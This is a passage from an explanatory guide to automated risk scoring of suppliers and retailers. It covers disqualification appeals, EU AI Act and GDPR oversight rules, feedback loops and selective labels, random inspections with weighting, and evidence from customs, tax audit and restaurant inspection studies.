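2. The department sends a charge letter listing the suspicious transactions. The shop has 10 days to reply.
3. If the reply does not persuade the department, it disqualifies the shop permanently, even for a first offence. The shop can ask for a fine instead, but only within the same 10 days and with proof that it already had an effective programme to prevent trafficking.
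4. The shop has 10 days to request a review by another officer in the department.
5. If that fails, it has 30 days to go to court, where a judge considers the evidence afresh.

A disqualification for trafficking takes effect as soon as the shop receives the notice and continues during the appeal. Under federal law, the government does not have to pay the shop for lost sales, even if the shop eventually wins.

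Courts have accepted transaction data as sufficient proof. The statute allows the department to rely on "inconsistent redemption data" and electronic transaction reports. In *Idias v. United States* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld a disqualification based on this data, although nobody had caught the shop trafficking. In *Irobe v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2018), another appeals court held that the shop must show it is more likely than not that it did not traffic. It also upheld a judgment against the shop without a trial, because the shop's explanations did not create a real dispute about the suspicious patterns.

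A shop therefore needs evidence about particular transactions. Suppose a halal grocer's customers share a car once a month and buy meat in bulk. They make large purchases, spend most of their benefits in one visit, and sometimes use the same card twice within minutes because a relative forgot something. The charge letter would list these as three suspicious patterns, although one shopping habit caused them all. The grocer could answer with itemised receipts, a price list showing a $180 box of goat meat, and statements from the customers who bought it.

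Stock records can also help. If the shop took $40,000 in benefits over three months and marks up its food by 30%, invoices for $25,000 of food would cover only $32,500 of sales, while invoices for $35,000 would cover $45,500. The larger amount would make the shop's account plausible, though it would not prove that every sale was honest, and the shop would need still more stock to supply its cash customers. Ten days is very little time to assemble all this if the letter lists 300 transactions.

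The department has a reasonable argument for using patterns in payment data. Undercover visits are expensive, and a careful trafficker deals only with familiar customers, so the data may be the only evidence. But this justifies an investigation more easily than a permanent ban. A fairer procedure would give the shop longer to answer, compensate it for lost sales after a successful appeal, and require evidence from outside the payment data before a permanent ban. The government's success in court doesn't show how accurate ALERT is, because an honest shop with poor records can also lose.

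### The EU AI Act and human oversight

Most supplier scoring falls outside the EU AI Act's strictest rules for business software, which impose detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, and several kinds of policing and border control. It does not include scoring companies for forced labour, unauthorised subcontracting or unsafe food.

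Some supplier models could still count as high-risk. The employment category covers software that makes decisions about people's working relationships or evaluates their performance, so a brand that scores individual home-based sewers may be running a high-risk system. If a vendor sells one product for scoring both companies and individual borrowers, scoring the borrowers would be high-risk. However, systems meant for administrative work by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, according to the act's introductory text.

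For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products already covered by EU safety rules.

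A buyer outside these rules can still use Article 14 as a checklist. But an organisation could comply with it and still treat suppliers unfairly, because the article is about whether the overseer can control the software. It does not give a supplier the right to see the evidence against it or respond.

### Why data protection law helps few suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives more direct protection, but only to people, and most suppliers are companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

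The EU's highest court extended this protection in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to sign, carry out or end a contract.

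The reasoning fits supplier scoring well. If a buyer rejects almost everyone whose score exceeds 60, the vendor has in practice made the decision, even if the buyer signs the rejection letter. A limited company has no rights under the GDPR, but the judgment can help a self-employed farmer, a skipper who owns a boat or a tailor who trades under their own name. The GDPR can protect these people even if they live outside the EU, provided the buyer or vendor processes their data through an establishment in the EU.

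A factory owner named in a news-screening report can ask to see the report and correct mistakes, because it contains personal data. It is doubtful that Article 22 also applies if the buyer's decision concerns only the company. A limited company named in such a report has to rely on its contract with the buyer and any appeal the buyer offers.

A few laws protect supplier companies directly. The EU's directive on unfair trading practices in the food chain generally bars larger buyers from cancelling orders of perishable food with less than 30 days' notice. A grower who loses an order because of a false flag may be able to rely on this rule, whether or not software was involved.

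### An appeal that can change the result

An appeal works only if the supplier knows about the decision. A company that fails the Moody's forced labour check, for example, does not see the result, so it may never find out why a buyer stopped contacting it. Before any penalty, the buyer should send the supplier the finding and the evidence behind it, leaving out anything that could identify a worker. The supplier should again have at least 30 days to reply, and longer if it needs records from its own suppliers.

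Someone who had no part in the original finding should decide the appeal and have the power to reverse the finding. The penalty should normally wait until the appeal is decided. If waiting would put workers in danger, protective measures can continue, with the same end dates as before.

Even a good appeals process leaves many false positives uncorrected. In the running example, a careful reviewer confirmed the flags on 78 innocent suppliers. If half of them appeal and four-fifths of those succeed, the buyer clears 31 and leaves 47 with a finding against them. Those that don't appeal are likely to be small firms that lack the staff, language skills or money to do so, so the buyer should offer a translator and accept evidence by phone.

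A supplier that wins should receive a written correction it can show to other customers. The buyer should send the same correction to the vendor that supplied the score and to anyone it told about the accusation. It should also restore cancelled orders where it can, and pay for the losses it caused where it can't.

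## Returning review results to the model

Once a review and any appeal are over, the buyer has information about the supplier that the model lacked when it raised the flag. The buyer can retrain the model on the reviewers' findings to keep it from repeating mistakes. But the model's flags determine which suppliers get reviewed, so this feedback loop of flags, reviews and retraining can also strengthen the model's errors.

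### From finding to label

A confirmed finding becomes the label "violation", and a cleared one becomes "no violation". Each label covers only the type of violation and the dates the reviewer examined, so the sweater factory's label is "no unauthorised subcontracting, January to June". If an appeal reverses a finding, the label has to change too.

Unresolved cases should get no label. Leaving them out of the training data can still distort the model, because suppliers who hide violations well are likely to be among them. The team can test for this by training two trial models, one that counts every unresolved case as a violation and one that counts none. If both rank suppliers in nearly the same order, the unresolved cases matter little. Otherwise, the team should resolve some of them before it trusts a new model.

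The team should check the data attached to a label as carefully as the label itself. If it trains on the sweater factory's original record, with orders at 130% of capacity and the label "no violation", the model will learn that orders above capacity don't indicate a violation, and may then miss a factory that really does take more orders than it can fill. The training record should show the corrected figure of 93%, with the original kept separately. When the data are wrong, the team should correct them, and retrain only when the data were right but the model gave them the wrong weight.

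### Finding what causes the false flags

Suppose reviewers have examined all 964 flags in the running example and correctly identified the 180 violations. A full order book was a main reason for 240 of the flags, and only 12 of those were correct, a precision of 5% compared with 19% for all flags. According to the reviewers' notes, 200 of the 228 false flags relied on a capacity figure more than two years old.

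The team updates the old figures and scores every supplier again. If 190 flags disappear, 186 of them false, precision rises to 23%, but the model no longer flags four real violations. Rescoring is necessary because a feature can appear in most of the false flags simply by appearing in most flags. Removing the feature altogether might cause the model to miss many more real violations.

Adding features can make a model worse when its labels are biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) disputes the widely shared belief that extra data either improve a model or do no harm. If inspectors have mostly visited one region, adding region as a feature helps the model predict where inspectors found violations in the past. The new version will do better on any test that uses the same labels, even if it is worse at finding violations elsewhere.

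### Retraining and comparing versions

The team can then retrain in this order:

1. Save the old model with its threshold and a copy of the software that prepares its data.
2. Train the new version on the original data plus the older findings, for example those from January to September.
3. Test both versions on the findings from October to December, using only data that were available when each supplier was scored.
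4. Set the thresholds so that both versions flag the same number of suppliers.
5. Run the two side by side for a few months, and have reviewers examine cases on which they disagree.
6. Switch to the new version if it does better, but keep the old one in case the team needs to go back.

Without the fourth step, a new version could appear to have fewer false positives only because it flags fewer suppliers. The fifth saves a great deal of work. If each version flags 964 suppliers and they have 850 in common, which version is more precise depends only on the 114 flagged by the old version alone and the 114 flagged by the new one alone.

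In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to choose between image classifiers. Their software requests the correct label only when it could change the choice of classifier. On one set of blurred and distorted images, it reached 79.3% accuracy with about 612 labels, while another selection method needed 7,065 labels to reach 79.2%.

They also show that more labels can make the choice worse if the sample of cases is biased. Let Δ be the better version's true advantage in accuracy, b the bias in the measured advantage, σ the standard deviation of a single comparison and m the number of labels. The probability of choosing the worse version is

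Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the new version is 2 percentage points more accurate, but the sample favours the old one by 5 points, and σ is 50 points. With 100 labels, the team has a 73% chance of keeping the worse version. With 1,000 labels, it has a 97% chance.

A team can easily create such a bias by reviewing only the old version's flags, because it will never see the violations that only the new version would catch. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in courts and hospitals, where the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

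### What feedback has achieved

Reported improvements from feedback can be large. Koli, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven IRM*, describe software from their company, Vectoredge, that scores employees' computer activity for signs of data theft and other misuse. Security analysts could correct a score with a slider, and the software retrained once it had collected enough corrections. The reported false positive rate fell from 42% to 30% after one round of feedback and to 17% after a second. The share of real threats missed fell from 18% to 15% and then 12%.

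The study gives some reason to think that feedback can reduce false alarms when analysts see many cases and can judge them quickly. But it had no comparison group without feedback, so other changes over the 12 weeks might explain part of the drop in false alarms. Some of the data came from a simulated company. The experts and administrators who labelled the test data may also have supplied the feedback, in which case the model may have learned their preferences rather than how to recognise real threats.

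The figures are also inconsistent. Every real threat is either detected or missed, so the two rates should add up to 100%, but the paper reports 65% detected and 18% missed at the start, and 85% and 12% at the end. It also gives the same starting error rates for both an older set of rules and the first AI model.

A team reviewing suppliers would get its answers far more slowly than one reviewing employees, because employees generate new records all day, while a factory visit can take weeks to arrange. A false positive rate of 17% would also still be poor for suppliers. In the running example, a model with that rate would flag 1,666 innocent suppliers, more than twice the original 784.

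Kadam (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation*, reports a smaller gain for payment fraud, with expert feedback raising the AUC of 17 algorithms by an average of 7.24%. This is weak evidence too, because some of the algorithms started with an AUC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing and suggests a fault in the test. Kadam raised the scores further by spreading each expert's judgement to transactions that shared details such as a phone number. A buyer who did this with suppliers might flag every firm in an office building because they share an address.

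### Labels exist only where someone looked

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains the basic difficulty with an example from the courts. A judge learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the defendant is released on bail. Released defendants are not a random sample, so their behavior can't show how the others would have behaved. Supplier labels have the same problem because reviewers rarely examine suppliers the model hasn't flagged.

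Selective labels prevent the model from learning about violations it doesn't already recognise, and they can also produce false positives. Suppose 100 factories have identical records, but an inspector has heard rumours about 20 of them and visits only those. Ten of the 20 are in violation, as are four of the other 80. A model trained on the visits will learn that half of all factories with such records are in violation, when the true share is 14%.

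*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* proves that the standard formula for updating a model remains correct if investigators choose cases using only information that the model also has. An inspector who chooses a factory because of a rumour breaks that condition. A team should therefore record why it inspected each factory, including any rumours or tips, so that the model does not attribute their effect to the factory's other features.

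Acting on a flag too early can prevent the team from getting a reliable label for the case. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that when an online shop automatically blocks a suspicious purchase, it may never learn whether the purchase was fraudulent. A buyer who drops a supplier because of a flag has the same problem. If the team then records the lost contract as a confirmed violation, it trains the model on the model's own unverified prediction.

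### When the score becomes the label

Reviewers who agree with the model too readily can also put its unverified predictions into the training data. In the earlier example of automation bias, a reviewer accepted half of all flags unchecked and so confirmed 602 flags, 171 on real violations and 431 on innocent suppliers. The team would record a precision of 62% (602 of 964 flags), when the true precision is 19%. Retraining on these results would strengthen the features that caused the 431 mistakes, and a test against the same reviewer's findings would make the model appear to improve.

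Software design can make this worse. In the Vectoredge system, a score becomes final if no analyst changes it. Analysts changed only 12% of scores, and the rest could include both scores they had carefully checked and scores they had barely looked at.

A supplier team should use a finding as a training label only if the reviewer recorded evidence other than the score. The team can also compare the reviewer's provisional view with the final finding. If reviewers often shift their views towards the score without citing new evidence, the team should keep those findings out of the training data until someone has rechecked them.

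### Two regions with the same violation rate

A feedback loop can preserve an old bias even when every inspection is accurate. Suppose a buyer has 1,000 suppliers in the north and 1,000 in the south, and 5% of each group are in violation. Because of an old news story about the north, the buyer inspects 160 suppliers there and only 40 in the south, chosen at random within each region. Inspectors find 8 violations in the north and 2 in the south.

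If the buyer divides the next 200 inspections in proportion to the number of cases found, the north gets 160 again and the south gets 40. On average, the inspectors find another 8 cases in the north and 2 in the south, so the 80–20 split continues indefinitely. The inspectors find cases at the same 5% rate in both regions (8 out of 160 and 2 out of 40), but the higher count in the north seems to give the buyer strong evidence that the north is worse.

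The outcome can be worse than a permanent 80–20 split. Forty inspections in the south have a 13% chance of finding no violations. A buyer that allocates inspections by last year's cases would then send no inspectors to the south, and would never send any again because it would have no new cases from there.

Small real differences also grow. If the rates were 6% in the north and 5% in the south, and each region started with 100 inspections, the ratio of northern to southern inspections would grow by a factor of 1.2 each year on average. The north would get 86% of the inspections after ten years and 97% after 20.

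*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this process mathematically. It shows that software that directs police patrols and then learns from the crimes those patrols discover can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. It also shows that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. Complaints to a workers' hotline would probably help a buyer in a similar way, provided that workers in both regions know about the hotline and feel safe using it.

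Comparing rates corrects the error in the example, but 2 violations in 40 inspections are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. The buyer therefore needs more inspections in the south before concluding that the regions are equal. The inspectors must also choose suppliers the same way in both regions. If they visited only the most suspicious suppliers in the south but also visited much less suspicious ones in the north, the south would look worse than it is.

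### Suppliers who learn what the model looks for

Suppliers can change their behaviour to avoid a flag. A factory that learns that low prices attract attention could charge the normal price and return part of it as a rebate. If half of the 180 flagged violators in the running example found a way to stay below the threshold, and the number of innocent suppliers flagged stayed the same, precision would fall from 19% to 10%.

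The feedback loop can then train the model to miss suppliers that hide their violations. If a reviewer clears such a factory because its prices look normal, the model learns from the new label to classify similar factories as innocent. A fall in the number of flags is also ambiguous, because a supplier that has stopped breaking the rules and one that has started hiding violations can produce the same data. Distinguishing between them requires an inspection that gathers evidence beyond those data.

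A flagged supplier needs to see the evidence against it, but the buyer doesn't have to publish the model's exact weights or threshold. The buyer can also give more weight to records that are hard to fake, such as electricity bills from the power company, than to questionnaire answers. Random inspections also help because a supplier can't avoid them by keeping its score low.

### Random inspections and how to weight them

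A random inspection gives every supplier some chance of being examined. Its results can therefore correct the model in places where flags would never have sent anyone. To combine them with inspections of flagged suppliers, the team records each supplier's chance of inspection and weights the result by the inverse of that chance. If supplier i had probability p_i of inspection, and y_i is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of violations among all suppliers is

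the sum of y_i / p_i over all inspected suppliers.

In the two-region example, a northern supplier had a 16% chance of inspection, so each result counts 6.25 times. A southern supplier had a 4% chance, so each result counts 25 times. The estimates are 8 × 6.25 = 50 violations in the north and 2 × 25 = 50 in the south, which match the true numbers.

The same weights work in training. A model learns by reducing its total error over the training cases, and the team multiplies each case's error by its weight before adding the errors up. A southern case then counts four times as much as a northern one, which on average cancels the effect of the extra northern inspections.

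This method cannot represent suppliers that had no chance of inspection, because no inspected case can stand in for them. It also fails if the recorded chances are wrong. For example, if every credible tip leads to a visit, a supplier with a tip is certain to be inspected, so its result should count once. Recording that supplier as a random pick would count its result many times.

Rare violations also make the weighted results noisy. Suppose the buyer in the running example reviews every flag and adds 300 random inspections of the 9,036 unflagged suppliers, 20 of whom are in violation. Each random result gets a weight of about 30. In about half of such samples, the inspectors would find no violation, and in the rest, each violation they found would count as about 30. One wrong label could distort the results as much. The team should combine several years of random inspections where conditions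 haven't changed much, and set a minimum chance of inspection so that no single case gets a very large weight.

### Choosing cases for what they teach

A model learns much more from some inspections than from others. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* simulated insurance claims with two features that contributed equally to the risk of fraud. When the insurer always investigated the highest-scoring claim, it kept choosing claims with the maximum value on both features. The model could learn the features' combined effect from these claims but not how much each one contributed, and it still had the wrong weights after 1,000 investigations. When the insurer chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their scores, the claims had a mixture of values and the model learned the correct weights.

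A clothing brand could make the same mistake by inspecting only factories with both a price cut and a full order book. It would never learn that the order book matters far more than the price cut, and it would keep flagging honest factories whose only unusual feature was a low price.

Drawing suppliers for inspection in proportion to their scores need not waste many inspections. If the scores in the running example were calibrated, they would add up to 180 for flagged suppliers and 20 for unflagged ones, so about 90% of inspections would go to flagged suppliers.

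Active learning is a more deliberate method, in which the model helps to choose the cases whose labels would improve it most. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, developed a version for imported goods. They give each shipment with fraud score s an uncertainty of

1 − 1.8 × |s − 0.5|.

The uncertainty is 1 when the score is 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when the score is 0 or 1. The software combines this uncertainty with the expected revenue and an estimate of how much the shipment's label would change the model. It then chooses shipments that differ from one another, so that officers don't inspect many nearly identical ones.

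Reviewing only the most uncertain cases would create a new kind of selective label. A supplier team that uses active learning should give every supplier at least a small chance of being selected for review and record that chance, so it can weight the results correctly.

### Customs inspections in three countries

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas on several years of customs records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, so the researchers knew what any selection method would have found. They started with one month of data and reduced the simulated inspection rate from 100% to 10% of shipments. They then retrained the model every week on the shipments it had selected.

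The table compares a system that always inspected the highest-scoring shipments with one that chose a tenth of its inspections at random. Revenue is given as a share of the most any system could have collected with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Shipments with fraud | Revenue from top scores only | Revenue with 10% random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
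| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Random picks made little difference in two countries but prevented a collapse in the third, country T, where trade was changing quickly. For one group of products, another country had overtaken the two main sources of 2015 by the later years. A model that kept selecting familiar importers for inspection had little chance of detecting this change.

The breakdown for country T shows how this produced false positives. About 12% of the shipments chosen by the top-scores system were fraudulent, compared with 28% for a system that spent a tenth of its inspections on exploration (both percentages are calculated from the researchers' figures). The top-scores system also chose 255,221 shipments that the other system did not. Only 5.9% of those were fraudulent, which is below the national average, so the model did worse on them than random selection would have. The top-scores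 system inspected 1,392 importers in total, while the other system's exploratory picks alone covered 8,744.

In the simulation, one importer brought in 59 shipments over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, and none was inspected. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud, and the retrained model caught later ones. Such discoveries can take a long time, because officers who pick one shipment in 100 at random have only about an 8% chance of opening at least one of eight fraudulent shipments.

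Active learning helped most when the model had no other source of good labels. In country T, a system that chose inspections only at random collected 11% of the possible revenue, while one that used only active learning collected up to 50%. But when 90% of inspections went to the highest scores, the best active-learning method raised the share collected only from 56.7% to 57.7%. A buyer who mostly reviews the highest-scoring suppliers can therefore start by choosing the rest at random.

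The best share of inspections to use for exploration ranged from 1% in country M to 30% in country T, so no single share suits every country. On artificial data covering only one year, random picks slightly reduced revenue, from 30.3% to 29.1%. The simulations replayed past trade, so importers could not react to the new system.

Another way to cope with few labels is to learn from shipments that nobody inspected. *GraphFC* links shipments that share an importer or a product code, and learns how they are related from both inspected and uninspected ones. Such methods are needed because about 40% of the 90 countries it covers physically inspect fewer than 5% of shipments, and ordinary models in its tests performed much worse when fewer than 30% of shipments had labels. But the researchers created that shortage by removing labels at random, so their test doesn't show what happens when officers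 have inspected only the shipments they already suspected.

### Tax audits with two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns because they look suspicious and about 15,000 a year at random. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a risk model. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve the purposes of both types.

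The researchers used random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose true results were known. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. In the first two years, it chose at random. They repeated the test 20 times with different samples.

In the weighted method, the software sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, favours the riskier groups, and draws returns at random within each group. It then uses the inverse weights described above to estimate the average amount of unreported tax. The table gives the total found, the estimate's average error and standard deviation over the 20 tests, and the share of audits that found less than $200.

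| How the agency chose | Tax found | Average error | Variation | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest scores plus about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted random choice | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The weighted method removed nearly all of the average error and found only about 5% less tax than auditing the highest scores did. The uncertainty ranges for the first three totals overlapped, so that loss may be partly due to chance. Fully random audits found less than a third as much tax.

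The weighted method removed the average error, but individual estimates could still be wrong. Counting both average error and variation, the typical error was about 31% for the weighted method, 19% for highest scores only, and 10% for the simple mixture. Henderson and colleagues prefer the weighted method because public agencies need estimates that are right on average, and agencies could reduce its variation by giving low-risk groups a higher minimum chance of audit. A buyer with only a few hundred inspections may do better with the mixture, as long as it remembers that the estimate can be consistently too high or too low.

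Always auditing the highest-scoring returns brought in the most tax here, unlike in country T. The researchers suggest that the agency still saw varied cases because the mix of returns changed enough from year to year and the model made enough errors. They warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. The model also started with two years of random audits, which gave it much broader training data than most supplier models get.

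Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, found no benefit from exploration on three standard datasets. They argue that if a person must verify every fraud, the aim should be to show that person as many real frauds as possible. Methods that used their first 100 picks on informative cases immediately fell behind the method that chose the highest-scoring cases, and did not overtake it. However, only one of the datasets concerned fraud, and all three were fixed, so nothing new appeared that exploration could have found.

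Together, these studies support exploration when suppliers or trade routes change and when the first labels came from a narrow group. When conditions are stable and the original data are broad, exploration may not uncover more violations, but a small amount takes little effort and can show the buyer that conditions have changed.

### The cost of inspecting suppliers nobody suspects

Suppose reviewers in the running example give up 50 desk checks of low-ranked flags, each worth about 1,800 euros after costs, and check 50 random unflagged suppliers instead. Only about 0.2% of unflagged suppliers are in violation, so each random check loses about 445 euros. In total, the change costs about 112,000 euros a year. Each violation found brings in 25,000 euros, so the random checks pay for themselves if they help the model find about five more violations a year.

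That is plausible in a business like country T's customs service but doubtful in a stable one. A buyer can start by choosing 5% or 10% of its inspections at random and adjust the share after a year or two. It should raise the share if random inspections find violations unlike those the model flags, or if the precision of the flags is falling for no known reason. One year without a discovery is not a good reason to stop, because random samples will often contain no violations when violations are rare.

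Besides costing money, random inspections may make honest suppliers less cooperative. More than half of the random tax audits found almost nothing, and Henderson and colleagues note that people who have done nothing wrong can find an audit unfair and may comply less afterwards. A buyer should tell the supplier that it was chosen at random, pay for the inspection and keep the selection off the supplier's risk record. It can also add random checks to visits that its quality inspectors already make, as long as it accounts for the suppliers those inspectors never visit.

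Inspections of randomly chosen suppliers must be thorough enough to find violations. If flagged factories get a two-day visit with private interviews and random ones get a quick look at their paperwork, the random group will seem cleaner than it is, and the model will learn to score unflagged suppliers as safe. To limit the cost, the buyer can give every randomly chosen supplier a desk check and randomly select some of them for a full visit. A supplier with a 3% chance of a desk check and then a one-in-five chance of a full visit has a 0.6% chance of a full visit overall, and the team should use that figure when it weights the visit's result.

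## Testing whether the system works

A buyer can use random inspections to test the system as well as to retrain the model. The test has to cover the reviewers and what happens after a flag, because an accurate model doesn't help if reviewers misread its flags or suppliers carry on as before. The test needs several measures, each with something to compare it against.

| Measure | Compare it with | Evidence needed |
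|---|---|---|
| Precision among flags | The violation rate in a random sample of all suppliers | A second check of some findings by people who don't know the first result |
| Violations missed | The number found among flagged suppliers | Random inspections of unflagged suppliers |
| Time to detection | The old schedule, with the same number of inspections | The date of each inspection and, if possible, when the violation began |
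| Errors by region and supplier size | The same errors in other groups | Enough thorough inspections in every group |
| Reviewers' decisions to clear flags | The share of flags that are false anyway | Later checks on a random sample of cleared suppliers |
| Harm prevented | Similar suppliers that the buyer left alone | A randomised trial |

### Falling flags and high confirmation rates

The number of flags is a poor measure of whether the system works, though it is easy to put on a dashboard. It can fall because suppliers have improved, because they have learned to hide violations, because a news feed has stopped working, or because somebody has raised the flagging threshold.

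A higher threshold can make a worse system look better. Suppose a manager in the running example raises the threshold until the model flags 200 suppliers instead of 964, and 100 of the 200 are in violation. Precision rises from 19% to 50% and reviewers review far fewer false alarms, but the model misses 100 violations instead of 20.

A high confirmation rate may also mean that reviewers accept flags without checking them. Even when their findings are correct, a rising rate is ambiguous. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) point out in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that finding more violations is a success for targeting but a failure for prevention, since inspections are supposed to make violations rarer. They add that inspectors may guess that a restaurant near the top of their schedule has a high score and judge it more strictly. A buyer can avoid this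 by mixing flagged and unflagged suppliers on each inspector's list.

### Estimating the violations the model missed

In the running example, reviewing every flag finds 180 violations but misses the 20 among the 9,036 unflagged suppliers. Inspecting 300 of those unflagged suppliers at random would miss all 20 about half the time.

Finding none doesn't show that the model missed none. If a share r of unflagged suppliers is in violation, the chance of finding none in n random inspections is about

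(1 − r)^n.

This chance falls to 5% when r is roughly 3/n. Zero violations in 300 inspections are therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 90 missed violations. Recall could be as low as 180 / (180 + 90) = 67%, although its true value is 90%. The table gives the same 95% limits for other results.

| Violations found | Most that the model could plausibly have missed | Lowest plausible recall |
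|---|---|---|
| None in 300 | 90 | 67% |
| One in 300 | About 140 | 56% |
| None in 600 | 45 | 80% |
| Two in 900 | 63 | 74% |

The last row is the average result if the buyer inspects 300 suppliers a year for three years and conditions stay the same. A vendor that claims 90% recall for a rare violation should be able to say how many unflagged suppliers somebody inspected.

These limits assume that inspections find every violation. If they find only half of the violations among unflagged suppliers, finding none in 300 inspections is consistent with as many as 180 missed violations and a recall as low as 50%.

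Concentrating the inspections on suppliers just below the threshold finds more violations but gives a looser upper limit on the total number missed. Suppose 1,000 unflagged suppliers have scores in that range and account for 15 of the 20 missed violations. Two hundred inspections there would find about three. But the other 100 inspections would have to represent the remaining 8,036 suppliers, and even if they found no violations, that group could still contain up to about 240. A buyer should therefore concentrate on the borderline to collect examples for retraining, but spread the inspections more evenly to estimate recall.

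Checking precision alone can miss a serious problem. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a language model that labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. Its false positive rate was below 1% in every group, so someone who read only the advertisements it labelled as remote would have been satisfied, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid more than the ones it caught, because the model tended to overlook a mention of remote work in a long advertisement, and long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs. A supplier model might similarly catch violations that leave an obvious trace and miss more careful offenders.

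Farahat also compared a person's readings with the salary visible and hidden. The reader's answers followed pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible. The difference was not conclusive, but hiding the risk score from inspectors is an easy precaution.

### Errors by region and supplier size

An average can hide the fact that one group of suppliers gets most of the false flags while the model misses most of the violations in another. This invented breakdown of the running example keeps the same totals.

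| | Small suppliers | Large suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent suppliers | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Innocent but flagged | 735 (9.4%) | 49 (2.5%) |
| Suppliers in violation | 160 | 40 |
| In violation but not flagged | 12 (7.5%) | 8 (20%) |

The model flags innocent small suppliers nearly four times as often as innocent large ones, and it misses large offenders more than twice as often as small ones. Workers at large suppliers are therefore less protected, even though small suppliers receive most of the flags.

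A random sample of 300 unflagged suppliers would include only about 64 large ones, and in three-quarters of such samples inspectors would find none of the eight offenders among the large suppliers. To compare groups, the buyer has to sample the group with fewer suppliers at a higher rate and weight the results.

### Whether reviewers were right to overrule the model

In the running example, 81% of the flags are false, so a reviewer who decided every case by tossing a coin would be right about 81% of the suppliers they cleared. A careful reviewer clears 724 flagged suppliers and is right about 706 of them, or 98%. A buyer should compare its reviewers' accuracy on the suppliers they clear with the 81% from coin tossing.

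Confirmed flags need checking too. The same reviewer confirms 240 flags and is wrong about 78 of them. If a second team rechecked 50 cleared and 50 confirmed cases without seeing the reviewer's findings, it would find about one wrong clearance and 16 wrong confirmations.

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) tested overrides in a city inspection department where inspectors choose which restaurants to visit. According to a draft of the study (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), the researchers gave inspectors lists that combined the inspectors' own top choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a random forest that also used data from the review site Yelp.

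The restaurants the algorithms chose had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors ranked highly. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit them, so much of the gain was lost. The researchers checked whether the inspectors had good reasons for this, such as shorter journeys, overdue visits, more serious violations or more popular restaurants, and found little sign that the inspectors' decisions improved any of these. Violations were recorded only where inspectors went, which could have distorted the comparison, but the researchers think this can't explain the whole difference.

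By contrast, Bachas and colleagues found that inspectors in the Senegalese tax experiment described earlier chose better cases than a risk formula did. A buyer therefore can't assume that either result will hold for its own reviewers. It should also test a simple rule alongside the model, because the average of past violations did nearly as well as the random forest.

### Chicago's restaurant model

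Food inspection offers some of the best evidence on these measures, because inspectors visit nearly every restaurant regardless of its score and cities often publish the results. In 2015 Chicago's health department began using a model to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The model predicts whether an inspector will cite a restaurant for a critical violation, such as keeping food at the wrong temperature. The city released the data and code, so outsiders could examine them.

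The city's developers tested the model by reordering 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 so that restaurants with the highest scores came first. Inspectors would have reached restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days sooner on average. The benefit varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and inspectors would have reached some of these restaurants later than they actually did.

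Kannan and colleagues found that the model's strongest feature was which group the previous inspector belonged to. The city had sorted inspectors into six groups to protect their identities. The strictest group had found critical violations in 41% of its inspections and the most lenient in 2%. By the model's weights, a restaurant with a 3% risk after a visit from the most lenient group would have a 35% risk after a visit from the strictest, all else equal. A critical violation at the last inspection raised the odds by only about half.

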